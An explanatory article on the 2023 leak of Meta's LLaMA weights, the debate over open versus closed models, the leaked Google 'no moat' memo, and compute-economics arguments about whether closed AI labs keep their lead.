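# The 2023 LLaMA leak, community inference optimisation and the lead of closed AI labs

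## What LLaMA was and how its weights became public

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023 and offered only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the model weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone with enough disk space could then have a copy. Volunteers soon had the smaller versions running on laptops and phones, and within weeks a leaked Google memo argued that the leading AI companies had no lasting advantage over these volunteers. People have disagreed since about how such copying affects those companies. It may end their lead, or the lead may survive because they own far more computing hardware than anyone else, or it may survive but bring in less money.

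### Weights, training and inference

A language model reads a passage as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It writes by adding that token to the passage and repeating the calculation. The calculation consists mostly of multiplications by a fixed set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to make the correct tokens more likely. Running the finished model to produce text is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

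For practical purposes, the weights are the model, and they fit in a file. In a talk excerpted in earthli's *Simon Willison on LLMs*, the programmer Simon Willison said that the model on his laptop was a 4.2 GB file and that anyone who opened it would find that "it's just numbers".

A developer can keep a model's weights private or release them. OpenAI keeps them private. Users of GPT-3 and ChatGPT send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. The Decoder pointed out at the time of the leak that this arrangement lets OpenAI control the applications and filter out violent or sexual content. Such models are called closed models, and a closed lab is a developer that keeps the weights of its best models to itself. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without permission, remove its safeguards,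 or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer cannot recall the copies. Meta's plan for LLaMA fell between the two approaches, since it would release the weights only to people it had vetted.

### Small models, long training

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) designed their models with the compute needed to run them in mind, as well as the compute needed to train them. In 2022, the DeepMind researchers behind a model called Chinchilla had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. They recommended building smaller models than usual and training them on more text, with about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights (or parameters). That rule doesn't account for the compute used after training. Every token a model produces requires a pass through its weights, so a larger model needs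 more compute each time someone uses it, while training happens only once. If many people are going to use a model, it makes sense to train a small one well past the point the rule recommends. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

Meta trained LLaMA in four sizes, all on publicly available text, two thirds of it from the web archive CommonCrawl. The table gives Meta's figures for each size, along with tokens per parameter and file size at two bytes per weight, which are calculated from those figures. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

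| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | File size | GPU-hours to train | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 13 GB | 82,432 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 26 GB | 135,168 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 65 GB | 530,432 | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 130 GB | 1,022,362 | 63.4% |

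LLaMA-65B was trained on 21 tokens per parameter, close to what DeepMind's rule recommended. Only the smaller models departed much from that rule.

LLaMA was expensive to train, even though it was cheap to run. Training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 Nvidia A100s, then the standard data-centre chip. Renting an A100 cost about $2 an hour that spring, so this run alone would have cost around $2 million. The whole project used nearly six times as much electricity as that run. Hardly any of the hobbyists who started using LLaMA in March could have paid to train it.

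The main claim was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, on most benchmarks. It led on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests with scores for both models, often narrowly, and on MMLU by 46.9% to 43.9%. LLaMA-65B was compared with two stronger models, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) and Google's PaLM (540 billion). It outscored Chinchilla on the common-sense tests and PaLM on all but two of them, but it trailed both on MMLU, with 63.4% against Chinchilla's 67.5% and PaLM's 69.3%. Touvron and colleagues suspected that it trailed because they had trained it on too few books. They had used 177 GB of books and papers, while the rival models had up to 2 TB.

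These results are good, but they show LLaMA matching research models that other labs had already described in print, not the best closed model. The same paper reports that a version of LLaMA-65B briefly fine-tuned on instructions scored 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 77.4% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which was already on sale.

### Why hobbyists cared about this one

Large language models with open weights existed before 2023. Meta had released a family called OPT on 3 May 2022, under a licence that, according to the model card in *OPT* (2022), ruled out commercial use. BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, followed that summer. The largest model in each family was about the size of GPT-3, which made it hard to run. At two bytes per weight, 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB, and an A100 GPU holds at most 80 GB. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their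 Stable Diffusion moment*, wrote that a GPT-3-sized model needed several A100s, each costing $8,000 or more. LLaMA-13B, by contrast, ran on a single older GPU.

That can't be the whole explanation, because small open models existed too. OPT came in 6.7-billion and 13-billion versions, and *$\mu$-MoE* (2025), a later paper that used them for experiments, lists dimensions that match LLaMA's two smallest models in number of layers and width. The small OPT models were easy enough to run but weren't very good. Even the 30-billion OPT model scored only 26.1% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gets 25%. LLaMA-7B, with less than a quarter of the weights, got 35.1%. Willison wanted a model about as capable as GPT-3 that he could run at home and take apart, and none of the dozens of open models released before LLaMA had suited him on all three counts.

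### The leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, offered the model under a noncommercial licence for research, with access "on a case-by-case basis" for academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the same day that the company was "committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported; Meta was not yet using LLaMA in its own products. According to Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed a download link to those it approved.

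The files appeared on 4chan as a torrent, which downloaders share by passing pieces to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on Thursday evening, Indian time, and attributes it to a user called "llamanon" in a thread about chatbots. It was still Thursday in Europe and America at that time, so time zones don't explain the difference. As a joke at Meta's expense, somebody then filed a pull request, a proposed edit to a project's files, on the company's own LLaMA repository, suggesting that it add the torrent link next to its application form to "save bandwidth".

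Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, made the files much easier to get. While waiting for the torrent to finish, he found among the files that had already arrived a working download link to Meta's own server, which Meta had emailed to the leaker. He published the link, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. About 90 minutes after starting work on a replacement, Presser had a full copy on a commercial hosting service and a script, llama-dl, that downloaded the weights from there. The download was 235 billion bytes, almost exactly two bytes for each of the 117 billion weights in the four models.

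Early users were unimpressed with LLaMA's output. In an interview with The Verge on 6 March, Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model pick words too randomly and did nothing to discourage repetition. He thought the output was close to GPT-3's once those settings were changed.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to remove uploads of the weights, and the site complied. Two weeks later Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), about llama-dl, a script for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the complaint to the original repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. Removing the script did not affect the torrent or the files people already had.

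Meta said little in public. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also said it would continue open research, as Guzman (2023) noted in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*.

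It is well established that the leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, told The Verge that he had compared them with the official copy and that they matched. The torrent also contained a personal download link, which worked until Meta closed it, and this is good evidence that the leak began with somebody's approved access. It is less clear who that was. Some people speculated that it was a Meta employee, but Presser doubted this and guessed that it was an outside applicant. He added that Meta could surely identify the person by matching the link against its records, but he was reasoning about how such a system would work, and Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge. There is also little reason to assume, as 80 Level did, that the person who opened the pull request was the leaker, since by then anyone could have copied the link from 4chan.

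### Warnings and defences

The warnings were mostly about misuse. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst of both arrangements, a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the closed lab Anthropic, worried that as more models circulated, somebody would be more likely to find a dangerous ability in one of them. But Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and had worked on open models, told The Verge that companies that saw their terms ignored would find it harder to share anything with researchers next time.

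Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answered the misuse argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been available for years, and that apart from one research study nobody had documented a malicious use. They argued that producing text is not the expensive part of a scam or an influence campaign, and that a spammer's problem is finding the few people who will fall for it. They also cautioned that companies selling closed models have an interest in exaggerating the danger of open ones. They proposed that people reconsider the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use over the next few months.

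Almost immediately, users prompted a chatbot built on LLaMA into producing hate speech. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the chatbot's creator maintained he had downloaded the model legitimately, so the case is weak evidence that the leak caused harm.

Three months later, on 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg about the "leak", putting the word in quotation marks. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how thin the protections were, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They granted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few firms from dominating the field. But they objected that a company can correct or restrict a closed model when people abuse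 it, and can do neither once the weights are out. They asked Meta to tell them by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own machines instead.

The letter offers mixed evidence. The senators reported that ChatGPT refuses to write a note from a fake son begging for money, while LLaMA writes it. That is accurate, but it compares a finished product with a raw model that nobody had yet trained to refuse requests. Judged by the test that Narayanan and Kapoor had set, the letter also lacks an example of serious abuse involving LLaMA. Its examples of serious abuse involve ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For LLaMA, the senators cited only automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the withdrawal of Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA, over false and troubling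 answers. However, three months is a short time for abuse to come to light, and fraudulent emails do not usually show which model wrote them.

Christopher Manning, who directed the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA did not pose an unacceptable risk, since it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He added that a better open model had since come out of the United Arab Emirates, so withholding LLaMA would have changed little. This is a reasonable defence of releasing LLaMA, but it doesn't address the senators' point about recall, which matters more as open models improve. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the senators' letter as intimidation, a way to pressure open models without passing a law. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told his staff that Meta remained committed to open science.

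He soon went further than the original plan. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned for chat. In its *Llama 2* repository, Meta offered the weights to "individuals, creators, researchers and businesses of all sizes". Users still had to request a download link, and the licence forbade certain uses, which is one reason the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, disputes Meta's use of the term. But most companies could now legally build products on the model, and Meta kept to open releases for years before it returned to closed models. In March, four months before Meta relaxed its terms, Willison had guessed that if it didn't, LLaMA would be remembered as proof that a language model could run on consumer hardware, and people would build on something else.

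## The argument that closed labs have no lasting advantage

A Google engineer watched volunteers work on LLaMA through March 2023 and concluded in a memo that they threatened Google more than OpenAI did. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A "moat" is a lasting competitive advantage, a usage that the investor Warren Buffett popularised (Fortune, 2023).

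An anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they had verified it, that it was only one employee's opinion, and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it. Love, Metz and Alba (2023) identified the author in Bloomberg's *We have no secret sauce* as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, who did not respond to their request for comment. A person familiar with the matter told them that Sernau had posted the memo internally in early April and that Google employees had since shared it thousands of times. The published version covers events up to 15 April, so he probably added to it after posting it.

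In July 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Nilay Patel of The Verge that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail (*Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, 2023).

### How small models were supposed to win

Sernau's argument starts with the leak. LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but he considered it the first really capable base model that outsiders had obtained. They no longer had to pay for the most expensive part of developing a model.

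The remaining work, fine-tuning, was cheap. A technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small correction to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sernau put the cost of one such fine-tune at about $100 for the most popular model sizes, with training taking less than a day. He wrote that experiments that had once taken a major research organisation now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

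Sernau then argued that these improvements stack. One contributor teaches the model to follow instructions, and others add dialogue, reasoning or tool use. Research groups around the world try different ideas at once and build on each other's results, so they can search far more widely than Google's staff can. He concluded that the accumulated fine-tuning would soon outweigh the disadvantage of starting with a smaller model. A lab that trains a giant model from scratch discards both its earlier training and everything people have added since. He therefore wanted Google to take models with fewer than 20 billion weights much more seriously.

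The claim that LoRA corrections can be stacked is the weakest step in the argument. Each correction has low rank, meaning that it can change a matrix of weights in only a few independent directions. Sernau replied that the sum of many corrections need not have low rank, which is correct. But LLaMA-7B's matrices are at least 4,096 numbers wide, so it would take at least 512 corrections of rank 8, a common setting, before the sum could reach full rank. His best example also didn't involve stacking. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from several universities, built the chatbot Vicuna by improving the training code for Stanford's Alpaca, but they applied that code to the original LLaMA weights, not to Alpaca's. They built on Alpaca's training recipe, and a lab that trains a new base model can use the same recipe on it, so starting again is much less wasteful than Sernau suggested.

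He also argued that small, carefully chosen datasets were replacing huge ones, and that volunteers could share them for free. However, much of this data came from OpenAI's models. Alpaca's developers used 52,000 samples from one of them, and Vicuna's used about 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT.

### The comparison with Stable Diffusion

Sernau thought Google should have foreseen this, because the same thing had just happened with image generators. Stable Diffusion's developers released its weights in August 2022, while OpenAI kept the weights of its own image generator, DALL-E, private. On 11 March, the day after he first ran LLaMA on his laptop, Willison compared its arrival with Stable Diffusion's. He recalled how much developers had done with Stable Diffusion once they could take it apart, and gave the recent example of ControlNet, an add-on that he thought had put Stable Diffusion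 ahead of DALL-E and its rival Midjourney.

The memo linked to Willison's post and built an argument on the comparison. Sernau wrote that in both cases LoRA made fine-tuning cheap, a separate advance (latent diffusion for images, the Chinchilla research for language) made good models smaller, and a great deal of outside work followed as soon as people had a good enough model. Stable Diffusion gained marketplaces, user interfaces and integrations with other products that DALL-E never got, and DALL-E, he wrote, became "increasingly irrelevant".

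The contest between image generators is the only finished one in the memo, so the argument depends heavily on it. Sernau was measuring cultural impact, though, not picture quality. Willison had also pointed out that language models like GPT-3 are much larger than image generators and cost more to build and run. If a community needs a new base model every year or so, that cost decides whether it can keep up. Sernau was more careful on this point than many people who quoted him, and wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether language models would go the same way.

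### Secrets, customers and Meta's free labour

In the rest of the memo, which is about business, Sernau argued that secrecy was hopeless because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. He thought it made no difference that OpenAI had stopped sharing its work, since it was already hiring Google's senior people. This is a good reason to think that closed labs can't keep secrets from one another, but a weaker reason to think that volunteers will learn those secrets, because a researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI joins another company that doesn't publish.

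Sernau expected customers to stop paying for models with usage restrictions once free, unrestricted ones were about as good. Companies couldn't legally build products on LLaMA, but individuals could experiment with it because nobody was going to prosecute them all. Hobbyists were also making models for their own use. Sernau had looked through their image models, which covered subjects from anime to landscapes, and thought the makers understood what they wanted better than Google ever would.

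Sernau named Meta as the one clear winner. Most of the outside work used Meta's architecture, so Meta could put the improvements straight into its own products and had in effect acquired "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Google had benefited similarly from Chrome and Android, and he wanted it to do so again by publishing the weights of some of its smaller language models. He accepted that Google would give up some control over their use, but thought it had no real control anyway because anyone with bad intentions could already download a different model.

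### Two wrong dates

The memo ends with a timeline, and at least two of its dates are wrong. Sernau wrote that the programmer Georgi Gerganov got LLaMA working on a MacBook on 18 March using quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and described this as the first practical way to run the model without a graphics chip. But GitHub's *llama.cpp* (2023) record shows that Gerganov created the project on 10 March. Willison ran it on his laptop that night. Sernau may have had a later, faster version in mind, but his date implies that the MacBook version followed the experiments on smaller devices. LLaMA ran on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, on 12 March, and Gerganov's code ran on a Pixel 6 phone on 13 March, at 26 seconds per token.

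The mistake about Vicuna is more serious. Sernau gave its release date as 19 March, but the Vicuna Team announced it on 30 March, a date that appears in the memo's own link to the announcement. The memo also reproduces the announcement's chart of the scores that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, gave to several chatbots. According to Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, Sernau added labels that put Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca, which makes progress look as if it was accelerating. With the correct date, Alpaca came 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA, and Vicuna came 17 days after Alpaca. Progress was still very fast, but the chart gives no evidence that it was speeding up.

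### Running a model, adapting it and building one

Of the timeline's nine entries after the leak, two concern inference, on a Raspberry Pi and a MacBook. Six concern fine-tuning: Alpaca, Vicuna, GPT4All, LLaMA-Adapter, Koala and Open Assistant. One concerns a new base model, which the chip company Cerebras trained from scratch. Sernau wrote that because of the Cerebras model, the community no longer depended on LLaMA, but he compared the model only with earlier copies of GPT-3, not with LLaMA.

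The memo's conclusion is broader than its evidence. Running LLaMA on a phone shows that people can use a language model without a company's service, and a $100 fine-tune shows that they can change how it behaves. Neither shows that they can train a successor to LLaMA, which they would need to do if closed labs kept training better base models. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The larger model is evidently Google's PaLM, which cost about $12 million to train by the estimate in Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, so he was comparing the cost of adapting one model with the cost of building another. Vicuna's fine-tuning cost about $300, but training the LLaMA model it was based on would have cost roughly $270,000 at that spring's GPU rental prices.

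Sernau also appealed to the history of software, writing that the modern internet runs on open source "for a reason". In 2026 the computer scientist Artzi objected in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that training a model takes far more hardware and energy, relative to its other inputs, than an ordinary open-source project does, and asked who would pay for it. Volunteers can write an operating system in their spare time, but they would also need money to train a model. Sernau's analogy is much better for inference and fine-tuning, where the costs are small.

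### What the memo predicted

Sernau set no deadlines for his claims and attached conditions to some of them. The table restates the claims so that readers can check them against later evidence.

| Claim in the memo | What would bear it out |
|---|---|
| Open models will eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI changes its stance | The best open-weight model outscores the best closed model available on the same date |
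| Fast work on small models beats slow work on giant ones | The strongest models have fewer than about 20 billion weights |
| Accumulated fine-tuning makes it very costly to start again | Leading developers mostly stop training new base models from scratch |
| Customers won't pay for restricted models when free ones are comparable | Closed labs lose sales, or have to cut their prices to match, as the performance gap narrows |
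| Outside research erodes the value of secrets | Outsiders reproduce closed labs' new methods within months |
| Meta is the clear winner | Meta gains on Google and OpenAI by using outsiders' improvements |
| Truly open models will replace the leaked weights | Developers move to base models that they may legally use |

The last of these came true quickly, though mostly through Meta's own Llama 2. The claim about customers is the hardest to test, because if people keep paying for closed models, a defender of the memo can always say that the free ones were not yet comparable.

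### Later versions of the argument

Willison endorsed the memo the day it appeared. He called it the most interesting thing he had read about language models in a while, and said the analysis would stand even if the document turned out to be fake. In his summary, the ability to train large models on expensive hardware was a much smaller advantage than people had thought. His support isn't quite independent evidence, because Sernau had borrowed the Stable Diffusion comparison from him.

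Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reached a similar conclusion. In an interview that MR Online dates to July 2024, he said that any moat built on closed AI would be "short-lived" and that OpenAI's secrecy would not stop others from catching up, as quoted in UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* The view reached many more people in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) and others profiled him. Liang did not think that $100 experiments would be enough to catch up. He accepted that innovation takes a lot of money, but said that what China lacked was confidence and the ability to organise talented people. He saw DeepSeek's lasting value in its team and what the team had learned, though Sernau would presumably have objected that team members can leave.

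By 2026 some writers were saying the memo had been right. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, wrote that it "appears to have come true", citing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 from z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. In the same article, it put Kimi K3 fourth on a widely used ranking and acknowledged that the leading closed labs were still ahead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also says that open models have caught up on capability and price, but it includes a September ranking with closed models in the top four places and open ones in the next four. Even if that counts as catching up, it did not happen the way Sernau described. Well-funded companies made both GLM 5.2, which has 753 billion weights, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, 140 times his suggested limit.

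Other recent versions drop the claim that open models will be better. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, a 2026 blog post, argues that models have little moat because users can easily switch between them, but that companies can still build one out of contracts and connections to their customers' systems. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, describes a harsher version among investors, and reports that the memo's title has become the main line of attack on the valuations of AI labs. These critics argue that models at about the same level are interchangeable, so buyers will choose the cheapest and competition will push the price down to the cost of running the model, which is itself falling towards zero. On this account, an open model only has to be close enough to the best that customers won't pay extra for the best. Nicolas thinks the critics are right about any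 single model but wrong about the labs, because by the time an open model matches a closed one, the lab has already released its successor.

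## Two arguments that the lead survives

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a fairly exact version of the idea that a closed lab will have moved on by the time an open model catches up with it. The paper is about what happens when training gets cheaper for everybody at once. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper training doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of a lab with a large budget, because that lab gets the same discount as everyone else and can buy far more with it.

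### The access effect and the performance effect

In their model, performance is a function of spending, *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute and *p* directly measures how good the resulting model is, such as how well it predicts text. The function *f* describes how efficiently money turns into performance. It depends on hardware, which determines how many calculations a dollar buys, and on algorithms, which determine how much performance those calculations yield. Both improve over time. The chips used for machine learning doubled in calculations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for that ImageNet score about every nine months.

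When *f* improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance than before, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs. Sernau wrote a good deal about access in his memo, but almost nothing about what the same improvements would do for a lab with Google's budget.

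If a new ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, improving efficiency lets a large lab reach that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then the lab's models are much better and may have abilities that nobody else's have.

An example with numbers, which does not come from the paper, shows how long the followers might wait. Suppose the leader spends *R* times as much on training as a follower. Efficiency improves *g*-fold a year for both of them, and the follower's budget grows *h*-fold a year. The follower's models then improve as if its spending had grown *gh*-fold each year. It reaches the leader's present level when (*gh*)ᵗ = *R*, which happens after

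*t* = ln *R* / ln(*gh*) years.

If the leader spends ten times as much as the follower, the follower's budget stays the same and efficiency triples every year, the follower needs 2.1 years to match the leader's current level. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the follower needs one year.

The lag can shrink while the performance gap stays the same, so a shorter lag doesn't show that the follower is winning. Suppose that both budgets stay constant and that every tenfold increase in effective spending adds ten points on some test. The leader is then ten points ahead every year, whatever the value of *g*. Faster progress shortens the lag only because both gain their next ten points sooner.

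A tripling each year is close to the usual estimate for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that better algorithms had doubled effective compute about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase a year.

### Leaders spend more and keep secrets

This basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues think both assumptions are too favourable to followers. Leading labs have raised their spending much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the leader in the example triples its budget each year while the follower's stays the same, the lag grows by a year every year, from 2.1 years to 3.1 after the first.

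The labs have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but almost nothing about GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips, which their staff probably get earlier and at lower cost than outside customers do.

Even public research may help large labs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They found less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and concluded that most of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach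 a more demanding one.

If this is right, the follower has a lower *g* than the leader. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, whose efficiency doubles each year instead of tripling, needs 3.3 years to reach the leader's present level. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in historical data and found it negligible. The experiments are more direct evidence, but they used networks with at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past progress as biased towards large training runs and considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to exploit it.

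Data on finished models fit the compute argument fairly well. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the training compute of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, and among smaller models, some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as others. This counts against Sernau's claim that Google had no "secret sauce", although such methods seem to matter least at the frontier.

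The study's sample doesn't follow the true frontier from the start, though. The best model in its first period, which ran to September 2023, was Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though the stronger GPT-4 was already available.

### When extra performance stops mattering

A leader's advantage is worth less if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up. Pilz and colleagues add that a ceiling can also be practical, when a task doesn't need better performance. An app that only has to recognise a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from a model that also knows rare words.

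In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that language models are approaching something similar because returns to compute diminish. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 on training each year with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit as algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. They measure performance by loss, or how badly a model predicts text, which has a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The leader pulls ahead at first, but gains less and less as it nears the floor, and the small developer narrows the gap. With these figures, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model, then shrinks towards zero. With an older estimate of the returns to compute, it peaks after about ten years.

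At the same growth rates, however, the lag lengthens by about eleven months every year, because the leader's spending keeps growing. The small developer ends up many years behind the leader, even though the leader's loss is only slightly lower.

A year later, all three researchers and two colleagues examined whether such a small difference matters. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that the gap must eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a maximum, the gap persists unless the measure grows extraordinarily slowly with compute. They describe two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Since the success rate can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one. The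 other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and always benefits from a better model.

The same two models can look nearly equal to an engineer who needs single steps done and very different to one who needs long jobs done. Suppose a single mistake ruins a job. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a job of 69 steps, while one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138, twice as many. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a buyer who cares about long jobs has a good reason to pay a lab that can afford that compute.

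This makes the convergence that *Meek Models* predicts less threatening to closed labs than it first appears. The evidence for this convergence was also thin. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of weights, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing. They found convergence when they compared models by price, but a cheap model may come from a developer with a very large training budget.

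### Holding on to users

A lab can also stay dominant after losing its performance advantage, through what Pilz and colleagues call winner-takes-all effects. It may build its model into products that people already use, as Google did with its chatbot Bard, which makes switching inconvenient. It may use early profits to grow until it can serve each customer more cheaply, or to shut out smaller competitors. In direct contests such as financial trading or litigation, even a small performance advantage can bring most of the reward, so the best model stays valuable there even when performance is near a ceiling.

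Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, had made a related argument in May 2023 in *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats*, a reply to the memo published in Interconnects. He agreed that a model gives its owner little protection, but he thought companies with many users had a data advantage, because their users constantly show them what people want from a chatbot. By his estimate, training a chatbot on human preferences took at least 100,000 comparisons between answers. Only about half the prompts in public collections of ChatGPT conversations were useful for training, while OpenAI and Google might each receive 100,000 prompts a day.

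Lambert also thought that habit would protect them, since a new product has to be about ten times better before the average user will switch. He offered this rule of thumb without evidence. It is more plausible for people who open ChatGPT out of habit than for companies that use a model through their own software and can easily switch suppliers.

### Training a model and running one

All of this concerns training efficiency, whereas the gains of 2023 were mostly in inference. They made LLaMA cheaper to run but no more capable, so the lag formula doesn't apply to them. Closed labs can also use faster inference methods to serve their own customers, and they have far more customers to serve.

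The formula also assumes that people can use only the models they train, but the volunteers got LLaMA without paying for any of its training. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who releases its weights lets others past the cost barrier. Each release does this only once, so to make another such jump, volunteers need somebody to pay for a better model and publish its weights too.

Cheaper inference still greatly helps people on a fixed budget, for whom *Meek Models* includes a separate calculation. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, they can run a model ten times larger. Such a model normally takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, because developers increase the training text along with the size of the model. At the ninefold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume, these users can soon afford to run the best model there is. After that, they gain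 no more performance until somebody trains a better model, which they have to rent if it belongs to a closed lab.

### Google's reply and SemiAnalysis's

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, based his disagreement with the memo more on research talent than on computers. In his July 2023 interview with The Verge's Nilay Patel, he pointed to the breakthroughs Google and DeepMind had made over the previous decade and said he would bet on them to make the next ones. When Patel asked whether this record was the moat, he replied, "I don't really think about it as moats", and said he was incredibly competitive. He also objected to open release on safety grounds, arguing that people who could not build a powerful system themselves could still adapt one for malicious purposes.

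In terms of the model, Hassabis was betting that Google would have a better *f* than its rivals. But an invention gives its inventor a lead only until others copy it, and Google had published the transformer, which OpenAI then used to build ChatGPT. Hassabis put less weight on compute than many people who argue for closed labs. He said he would not be surprised if making existing systems larger brought diminishing returns, and that an organisation with Google's resources could pursue both larger systems and new ideas.

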